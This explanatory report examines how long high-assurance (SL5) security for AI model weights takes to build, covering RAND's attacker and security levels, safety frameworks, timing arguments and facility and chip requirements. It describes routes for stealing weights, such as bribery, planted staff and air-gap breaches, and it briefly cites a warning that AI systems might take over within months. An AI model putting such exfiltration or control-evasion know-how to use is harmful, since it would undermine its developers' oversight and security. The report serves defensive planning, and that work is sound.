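# Lead Times for High-Assurance AI Security and the Case for Early Commitments

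## Top-tier state attackers, security levels and safety frameworks

High-assurance AI security means protecting advanced AI models against the most capable attackers, above all the intelligence services of major states. It uses ordinary information security but also affects how companies build data centres, choose hardware and vet staff, and some of that work may take years. A protection's lead time is the time from deciding to build it to having it work. Because some lead times look long, some people argue that AI developers must start well before their models are worth a top-tier state attack, and that only a written commitment made in advance will get them to start.

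### Model weights and why theft is permanent

A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. The weights are stored in a file, which is very large for a leading model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's filters, user monitoring or power to close accounts, because these controls operate on the developer's servers.

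The reference work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, and the security company Pattern Labs. It concentrates on weights partly because models cost far more to train than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

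Weights are valuable and also comparatively easy to guard, because an engineer can remember the idea of an architecture, but nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers.

When a model file is stolen, the developer still has its own copy and may not see anything missing. The thief can make as many perfect copies as disk space allows, and no one can recall them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in early 2024. Neither was a known state operation, so they are evidence that leaks are permanent, but not much evidence about state attackers. Legal takedown requests may have some effect on large models because, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed out, these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A foreign state with its own data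 centres would have little reason to comply.

Stolen weights are also useful immediately, because they give the thief a working model with no further research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with stolen research ideas, which are useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to act on them.

### Five attackers and the levels that answer them

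RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation and the tools and access that exist before it starts. Attackers in each category can do everything those in the category below can. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against attackers in the category with the same number.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation, up to | What they start with | Answered by |
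|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
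| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 experts, years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

RAND defines the upper security levels in weaker terms as the attacker gets stronger. SL3 is "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", which include world-renowned criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL4 is a system that can "likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", where "standard" means the kind of operation that the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 times a year. For SL5, RAND dropped the word "likely" and asked only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority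 operations" by the strongest such institutions.

An OC5 operation has a thousand people and a budget of a billion dollars, ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of OC4. Besides hackers, the staff includes specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, and RAND assumed that their expertise is years ahead of anything public. Their state gives them legal cover and can intercept communications for them. The budget may understate the threat, since a service that already has a stock of secret software flaws spends little to use one of them again.

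RAND described OC5 as the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most, so SL5 is worth its cost only if a model's weights would be a target of one. The *Threat Model* page of a standard for SL5 now under development assumes the same attacker and gives a reason to expect one. The page's main case is an AI company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get more and more of its best model's value from in-house research, and less from selling access to customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop others from having it. This forecast of motive is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any state already gives an AI developer such high priority.

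### How RAND built the scale

The security levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government information security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. With their help and a literature review, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the weights, in nine groups. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software, while others involve bribery, wiretaps or armed break-ins.

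RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public. The experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each attacker category would be to succeed with each route, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (above 80 percent). RAND sent tentative scores back to them for correction and held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. RAND generally assigned a defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks, but it also adjusted the levels by hand to add backup layers and reconcile conflicting advice.

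The scores show what each step up the scale adds. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for crime syndicates. Planting a spy as a job candidate scores 1 through OC3, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Digital access to an air-gapped network, which is completely separated from outside networks, scores 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5, as does armed break-in. RAND counts eight routes in its text that are open only to states, though its table of scores shows nine. A company that plans only for criminals could leave all of these routes unguarded.

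These scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND called the results a conceptual "center of mass" and not an average. More importantly, the scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the route is meant to beat. They therefore indicate which attacks a state could carry out, but not how often a complete SL4 or SL5 system would stop them, and RAND did not test such a system. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known cases will be too low.

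RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible", and that putting all the measures in place would likely take help from the national security community. It reasoned that no one can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. The SL5 list runs from fully isolated storage of the weights to eight independent layers of security, and several items did not yet exist in usable form. But RAND left out anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so "not possible" meant that someone still had to develop and build the missing measures. RAND warned that some of this work might take years. Its later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further into the engineering and describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models.

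### Where the experts parted ways

The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They argued over the details of SL3, with some wanting the bar a little higher and others a little lower. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including top-priority state operations, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

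If the optimists are right, a developer can stop at SL3 and has no special reason to plan SL5 work years ahead. If the pessimists are right, SL5 work achieves very little however early it starts. The case for long preparation therefore depends on a middle view, that SL3 is too weak but something stronger would really help. RAND's levels reflect that view, but as a reasonable compromise between experts who could not resolve their disagreement. It is hard for outsiders to resolve because the people who know best what OC5 operations can do are mostly not free to describe them.

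The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about rate limits, which cap how fast data can leave a system that holds the weights. Some considered them an extremely useful barrier with little downside, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The experts firmly agreed on good basic security infrastructure and on confidential computing, a hardware technique that keeps data protected even while a processor is working on it. Confidential computing was still immature in 2024.

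The scale has lasted despite this. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research ideas in 2026, they kept its five attackers and matched a new set of levels to them. They again expected that some measures at the top would need government support.

### How safety frameworks use levels

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but not which models need which level. Developers set that out in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of AI capability to the protections the developer considers necessary. The basic structure is an if-then rule. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the policy calls for stronger protections. In 2024 RAND observed that such frameworks had not yet set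 out concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known frameworks. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, described the commitment behind this rule, which was that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

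Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened that link in February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendation is security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier biological or chemical weapons, and for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The thresholds described here are from the February version. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times and lists version 3.4 as in force from July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to both thresholds.

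Anthropic's recommendation for automated research does not quite fit RAND's definitions. Developers would have to show that weight theft would not help users, even those backed by "top-tier states", to cause a catastrophe. Yet Anthropic expects roughly SL4 to be sufficient, and SL4 covers such states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, which could raise it above SL4.

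Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are easily confused with RAND's SLs. Each ASL is a tier of required protections, covering both safeguards against misuse by customers and security against theft. RAND's SLs concern only the theft of weights and are defined by the type of attacker. SL3 includes insider threats by definition, but since May 2025 the ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, so a company at ASL-3 has not necessarily reached SL3. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger at that tier comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may well be right for the models concerned. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used ASLs only for the protections on its existing models, because it found fixed lists of controls too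 rigid for future ones.

Does security against a top-priority state operation take so long to build that developers must commit to it in writing years before they have a model that needs it? Have their safety frameworks produced multi-year security roadmaps with dated milestones, named long-lead items, resources and reported progress?

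## The argument for committing years ahead

People who argue for early commitments seldom set out every step, and a reader can accept several of the steps without accepting the conclusion. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Models worth a top state effort may arrive within a few years, and with little warning.
2. The protections that could stop such an effort take years to put in place.
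3. Developers cannot add those protections quickly once the need is obvious.
4. Developers will not start the work early unprompted.
5. A written commitment will make them start, and nothing else will.

The conclusion is that AI developers should commit in writing, years ahead, to security against top-tier attackers.

The first three premises are about forecasting, building and buying. If they hold, a developer should start early, but it doesn't yet have a reason to publish a promise, since it could just hire the engineers and order the equipment. The case for commitments rests on premises 4 and 5, which are about how companies behave. Someone can accept the first three and still see no need for a commitment, either because they trust a well-funded security team to begin in time, or because they expect companies to stall but think a government contract would move them sooner than a promise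 would.

Premise 5 is also stronger than it needs to be. Even if a commitment is only one of several things that make an early start more likely, it may still be worth making, provided the burden is small. But it would then no longer be indispensable, and would have to be weighed against the alternatives.

Premise 2 is about how long the work takes at an ordinary pace, and premise 3 is about how far money and urgency can shorten it, so one can be true without the other. For example, energy specialists told Harris and Harris (2025), for the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project*, that the gas plants of several hundred megawatts used to power data centres take five to seven years to set up, but could take just over two if permitting and supply-chain bottlenecks disappeared. A government could remove much of that delay but a single company could not, so premise 3 can be true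 for a developer acting alone and partly false for a state.

### Where the lead-time figures come from

The most quoted figure is five years. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who went on to run the research group Palisade, used it in a February 2024 talk. He attributed it to RAND's 2023 interim report, which he read as suggesting that some SL5 research and development might take that long. He added that he did not know enough to judge the number and would love someone to prove it wrong.

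RAND kept the figure in its final report three months later. In the summary, RAND (2024) wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" and that it would be wise to begin soon. RAND gave five years as an example and did not work out a time for each measure. It also applied the figure only to the most advanced protections, such as physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy its weights. The summary also lists urgent basics, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND thought a developer that prioritized these could finish most of them within about a year.

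Despite the five-year figure, RAND generally recommended that organisations get one level's controls working well before they pay for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. It made an exception for organisations that have to climb several levels in a short time, such as a few years. They may need to start the higher levels' slow measures while still working on the lower levels. RAND left open whether any given developer is in that position. It did say that companies building models of unprecedented capability should have a clear plan for securing still more capable ones, but having a plan does not commit a company to completing it.

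Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more forcefully in a widely read manifesto of June 2024 that the infrastructure for securing model weights "probably takes many years of lead times", because it needs new hardware, very different computing clusters and several rounds of trial and correction. He also thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, was a real possibility in three to four years, so he concluded that a crash effort had to start at once.

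Those two estimates are hard to reconcile. Three to four years from June 2024 is mid-2027 to mid-2028. With a five-year lead time, the work should have started between mid-2022 and mid-2023, before Aschenbrenner wrote, and a three-year lead time would have left at most a year to spare. His call for a crash start makes sense if "many years" means three or four, or if late protection is still worth having. He seems to have had something like the second in mind too, since he warned that a developer caught unprepared would have to choose between continuing with weights that could be stolen and waiting while its lead shrank.

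Harris and Harris come closest to an itemised estimate. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers and data centre executives. One AI security expert who often works with leading developers told them that SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years under early 2025 conditions, with "massive investment". The same expert thought that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres built from the ground up, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. Harris and Harris report that construction alone can take well over a year. Achieving SL4 and then constructing a new data centre would therefore take roughly three years at the least. Doing both at the same time, as RAND suggested for organisations in a hurry, would save some of that time.

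This is still one unnamed expert's estimate plus a general remark about construction, in a report urging the US government to act. But the people who would build such a system also expect long lead times. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to requirements with long lead times, on the grounds that developers cannot retrofit them at short notice. The goal is to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The evidence for premise 2 therefore consists of informed judgements about a kind of facility that no AI company had built. These judgements support the claim that lead times run to years fairly well, but only weakly support any particular number of years.

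### Who is supposed to act

The sources agree about lead times but disagree about the remedy. RAND restricted its advice to what AI organisations could do themselves. Thiergart and colleagues also address developers first, but they ask companies to prepare and let each decide later whether to adopt SL5.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought that security of this kind was possible only with government help. He cited a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. Ladish argued for a partnership between companies and government, because he expected commercial incentives to carry companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4 but no further. Harris and Harris wrote about how a government-backed superintelligence project might work, with intelligence agencies helping to design the buildings and chips from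 the beginning. ("Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than people.)

For these three, premise 4 is an argument for a state programme. If they are right, a company cannot guarantee SL5 by committing to it. It could still commit to the parts within its control, such as how it designs its next site, what it requires of chip suppliers, and approaching the government early about the rest. Those commitments would be narrower and easier to keep than a promise to reach SL5 by a given date.

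On premise 4, RAND found it "unclear whether such actions will take place without proactive solicitation", which means roughly that somebody may have to ask. The request could come from a customer, a regulator or a company's own published policy, so the remark supports the need for some kind of prompt but does not single out written commitments. Aschenbrenner, Ladish, and Harris and Harris don't single them out either, and would prefer the prompt to come from the state. The best-known writing on lead times therefore supports the first three premises and partly supports the fourth, but the claim that only a commitment will work needs support from other sources.

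### Counting back from the need date

The need date is when a model worth a top state effort to attack will exist, so the protection must work by then. Subtracting the lead time from the need date gives the latest date to start work.

| Need date | Start, if work takes 2 years | Start, if work takes 3 years | Start, if work takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Early 2025 | Early 2024 | Early 2022 |
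| Early 2029 | Early 2027 | Early 2026 | Early 2024 |
| Early 2031 | Early 2029 | Early 2028 | Early 2026 |

As of December 2026, every start date in the first row has passed. The earliest, early 2022, came before RAND published even its interim report, so a developer would have had to begin without a public blueprint. Only the two-year programme can still meet a need date of early 2029. A five-year programme that has not begun would miss even a need date of early 2031.

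Nobody knows when high-assurance security will be needed, so a probability distribution represents the date better than a single year. These numbers are invented to show the method. Suppose the probability that the need arises is 20 percent in 2027, 25 percent in 2028, 20 percent in 2029, 15 percent in 2030 and 20 percent after that. A three-year programme that begins in January 2027 finishes in January 2030. It is late if the need arises before then, which has a probability of 65 percent (20 + 25 + 20). If the developer waits a year to begin, the programme finishes in January 2031 and the probability that it is late rises to 80 percent.

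If *N* is the need date, *s* the start date and *L* the lead time, the chance of being late is P(*N* < *s* + *L*). Delaying the start by a year raises that chance by the probability that the need arises in the year after the original finish date, which here is the 15 percent for 2030. The probabilities for 2027 to 2029 don't affect the increase, because a three-year programme starting in January 2027 would finish too late for those years even without the delay.

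On this measure, shorter forecasts oddly weaken the case for slow projects and strengthen the case for projects a developer can finish in months. Suppose bad news shifts the invented probabilities earlier, to 60 percent for 2027, 20 for 2028, 10 for 2029, 5 for 2030 and 5 for later. A project started immediately then has a 90 percent chance of being late, and one started a year later has a 95 percent chance. Waiting a year therefore adds 5 points to the chance of being late, compared with 15 under the original probabilities.

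This measure treats a protection that arrives a month late the same as one that arrives three years late. Counting the expected time during which a model worth stealing lacks protection changes the answer, and shorter forecasts now make waiting worse. If each need arises at the start of its year, the first distribution gives 1.3 years of exposure for a programme begun in January 2027 and 2.1 years for one begun in January 2028, so the delay adds 0.8 years. With the more alarming distribution, the figures are 2.3 and 3.25 years, so the delay adds 0.95 years.

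Which count is right depends on what the thief gets. The developer can't recover a stolen copy, but it goes on to train better models, and late protection can still cover those. On that view, exposure time is the better measure, but it is the wrong one for the scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most, in which a rival steals a model that can automate AI research just before progress accelerates and never needs to steal another.

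Developers can also influence the need date, since they build the dangerous model themselves. A company that pauses training, or keeps a model within limits until the protections are ready, delays the need date at least for its own weights. The pause commitment in Anthropic's earlier framework worked this way. It made a late security programme costly for the company but not dangerous, though it could not restrict a competitor's model.

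### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced a similar timing problem for over a decade. A large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and replacing that encryption everywhere is slow. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that the migration must be finished before such a computer exists, and even earlier for systems that protect long-lived secrets.

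*Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* (Mosca, 2017) states the rule with three quantities: the years data must stay secret (*X*), the years migration takes (*Y*), and the years until a quantum computer breaks the old encryption (*Z*). If *X* + *Y* > *Z*, it is time to worry. For example, data may have to stay secret for ten years, while migration takes seven and the quantum computer is fifteen years away. A message sent under the old encryption on the last day of the migration must then stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it in year 15.

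For model weights, *Y* is the lead time and *Z* is the time left until the need date. *X* mostly doesn't matter, because a spy who steals today's model gets only that model, which may not be worth a top state effort, whereas an eavesdropper can store today's encrypted messages and decrypt them later. Security will therefore be late if *Y* > *Z*, and Mosca warned that in that case systems would collapse "with no quick fix".

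Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe research ideas as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A method stolen in 2026 may still be useful for building a much stronger model in 2028. Aschenbrenner argued that research secrets need top-level security years before weights do. A developer that wants to protect both therefore has to start securing its ideas well before it has to start securing its weights.

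Mosca's comparison also gives a more plausible version of premise 3. He said that rushing a migration would be expensive and disruptive and would "lead to vulnerable implementations", not that it would be impossible. Similarly, a frightened and rich AI developer could probably build an isolated data centre faster than planned, but it might accept untested hardware or hastily vetted staff to do so, and top-tier attackers are good at finding such gaps.

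Later work on cryptography has replaced the single dates with probabilities. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes Mosca's inequality as a yes-or-no rule applied to a point estimate. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the timing of a migration as a problem of when to stop waiting, with Mosca's rule as the special case in which all the dates are certain. Anybody who publishes a deadline is therefore implicitly choosing how much risk of lateness to accept. On the invented distribution above, the chance of being late is 45 percent for a target of January 2029 and 65 percent for a target of January 2030. If a developer publishes a security target without its forecast, readers can't tell how much risk the developer has accepted.

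### How soon, and with how much warning

Forecasts of very capable AI moved sharply in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks two milestones close to the main situation that calls for SL5, in which a company has nearly automated its own research. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

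In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

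The evidence that persuaded them came from METR, an independent evaluator that had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR tracked an internal index that combines many test results into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. The public version of its report omits the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

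Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several other revisions from the same weeks. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also gave a section to the many sceptics. The idea had reached the defence press by 19 November, when Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027. Thiergart and colleagues cite similar forecasts from the companies themselves. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own.

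These forecasts make the first half of premise 1, arrival within a few years, quite credible. They are less independent than they seem, since many were made in response to one METR report about one company. They also predict when a capability will arrive, which can differ from when the security is needed. A foreign intelligence service might start its operation early to be in position when the capability arrives, or might not notice the capability for some time.

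The changes in the forecasts are better evidence than their current values for the second half of the argument, that there will be little warning. In under three months, a group of professional AI forecasters went from saying their forecasts had "hardly changed" to reporting a date at least a year earlier for their most bullish member. A company that had set its schedule by the August forecast would have lost a year of a three-year programme by November. Forecasts can also move later, and the group had promised to update in both directions, but a developer that has waited cannot recover the time.

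Another objection is that there is no need date, because the need grows gradually. RAND called its attacker categories thresholds along a continuum. A state may begin with routine espionage, spend more as models become more useful, and only gradually give them top priority. Aschenbrenner conceded something similar when he wrote that American security only had to stay ahead of the intensity of Chinese espionage, which he did not think had peaked. If so, a developer could raise its defences in steps and treat each rise in attacks as a warning of the next.

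That works for protections a company can strengthen a little at a time, such as monitoring or access rules, but it works badly for a building. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a top-priority operation against a developer is 5 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 35 percent in 2029 and 60 percent in 2030, and that the developer considers an isolated data centre worth its cost once the chance passes 30 percent. It needs the building at the start of 2029. If construction and testing take three years, it should have begun at the start of 2026, before the risk had reached even 5 percent. Because the risk rises gradually, each protection is needed by its own date, but the developer must still commit to the slowest ones when attacks give it little reason to do so.

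## Which buildings, hardware and staffing changes take years

The case for an early start depends on whether SL5 consists mostly of changes a company can make in weeks, such as tightening access rules, or of slower ones, such as building a data centre. The best list to check is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, who selected its contents for long lead times. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

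Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls, or required safeguards, in the first version, grouped into ten families. They took the controls from a large catalogue that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for high-security organisations, and added guidance for an AI company defending against a top-tier state. Fourteen of the 43 concern purchasing and suppliers, eleven concern networks and communications, four concern staff and three concern buildings. Most of the rest cover screening incoming data and checking which code may run. A separate chapter adds construction rules that have no equivalent in the catalogue.

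A company could put some of these controls in place in well under a year, such as an inventory of its suppliers, stricter access agreements for staff, and a rule that two people must approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that developers must plan for the requirements years in advance, but they give no measured lead time for any of the 43. Their draft is good evidence of what a developer would have to build, but much weaker evidence of how long that would take.

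RAND's 2024 list of SL5 measures is just as mixed. Some are settings or policies, such as making every model response take the same time (so that timing reveals nothing), having no backup way to recover lost encryption keys, supervising everyone who goes near the weights, and leaving a service broken if repairing it would require plugging in an outside device. Others need new buildings or products. These include a completely isolated network for storing weights, mathematical verification of key hardware, hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, and physical protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND also wanted eight independent layers of security at SL5, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed.

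SL5 also includes every measure from the four lower levels, so the lead time depends on where a company starts. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some SL4 work. This was a personal estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels.

### The isolated network and its site

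Thiergart and colleagues would move model development, training and the company's internal use of its best models onto an air-gapped network. The network could still span several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. At each connection, traffic would pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

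This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. An enclave holds the weights and every system that reads them directly, including the computers that train the model, run it, adjust it or examine its inner workings. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature may run there. The last defence is a hardware limit on outgoing data. If the limit is low enough, a thief who has got past every other defence would still need years to get the weights out.

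Such a limit could be tight. For SL4, RAND suggested capping all the data that leaves a protected system in a year at, for example, about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, everyone outside the enclave would share about 400 tokens a second. RAND also warned that a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, and advised assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller, which would leave about 40 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a threshold, but any limit of this kind rules out taking raw results away to study elsewhere.

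The work therefore has to be done where the weights are. Researchers would process results inside the enclave and send out only summaries, or have the strongest model write a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out. The enclave needs enough computers for this, and somebody has to decide how many before the building's power and cooling are designed.

The site matters even more than the size. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities are not allowed to connect by network, so large transfers between them would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. If so, a developer needs at least one place with enough power, cooling and chips for its largest training run. A company that has spread its computing over several medium-sized campuses would then need another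 campus or a much larger power supply at an existing one, because rebuilding a few rooms would not be enough.

A developer without a large enough site may wait longest for power. Harris and Harris's energy specialists estimated that a large gas plant would take five to seven years. Developers that already have enough space avoid this delay, which is one reason a single lead time for SL5 makes little sense.

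### Rooms built to intelligence standards

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most secret intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes these rooms as tightly sealed, with armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks, often with thick concrete walls and sometimes underground. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* applies a version of these rules to what it calls Red Zones, which are all the areas, including offices, from which somebody could reach the protected information.

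The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Pipes, ducts and cables must enter without breaking the barrier, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit only those with permission. Alarms cover the entrances and the interior. When protected material is outside locked containers, guards must respond within five minutes.

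Emission control is harder to add afterwards. Computers give off faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that can reveal what they are processing, and a well-equipped spy can record both from outside. A Red Zone therefore needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, which under the standard should be built in during construction as far as practicable. Racks that process the weights also need shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, across a wide range of frequencies.

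An operator would struggle to add all this to a working data hall. Shielding has to run under the floor and around every cooling pipe and power line, while the hall is full of expensive machines that the company wants to keep running. The rules also require several layers of protection around the Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, and a site with neighbours on every side has no land for a wide perimeter.

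*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concluded that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and "sometimes necessary". This claim is weaker but easier to believe than that of Thiergart and colleagues, who write that these capabilities cannot be retrofitted at short notice. A company could probably turn one floor of an office into a Red Zone without moving out of the building, as with other heavy renovations, but shielding a full data hall would mean emptying it first.

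Meanwhile, developers are building quickly. IAPS reported that US data-centre companies raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Few of these buildings are likely to have the necessary shielding, because current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough emission control outside classified sites (Foundation for American Innovation, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026). Owners would have to empty and rebuild any hall finished without shielding, or leave it out of the secure network.

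A developer that starts building early may also end up with an expensive building of the wrong kind, because the specification is unfinished. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves undecided how much shielding the racks need, whether an enclave needs its own building, a room or just a rack, and how far separate Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression. An architect would need most of those answers before drawing a plan. The right rules also depend on what the developer wants to protect, which it would need to decide before construction. Weights can sit in a locked hall, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a research idea. A company that wants to protect its ideas as well therefore has to extend the soundproofing to the rooms where its researchers talk.

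The draft standard would at least save time on approval. Government rooms of this type need official accreditation, whereas Thiergart and colleagues let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit an SL5 facility. The company would avoid waiting for an outside inspector but would also lose the independent check, and the Task Force lists the value of such self-certification among its unresolved questions.

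Harris and Harris estimate that building this kind of facility takes well over a year. Theirs is the only construction time available from people who have looked at such facilities, but it is based on interviews rather than records of finished projects, and it excludes design, site selection and power. According to a staff profile published by MATS, an AI safety research programme, the Task Force's engineers are now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading developers, which may lead to firmer estimates.

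### Chips and suppliers

AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. Each is attached to a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data and gives it instructions. In most systems the host can read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can copy the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even from the host.

In this design, data reaches the accelerator in encrypted form. The accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant memory before it decrypts the data and computes with it, then encrypts the results before letting the host back in. Data moving between accelerators also stays encrypted, since a large model runs on many of them at once. Each chip carries an identity key from the factory and uses it to prove to others which software it is running. The chip also has to resist someone who opens it up, because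 the weights are unencrypted while it computes.

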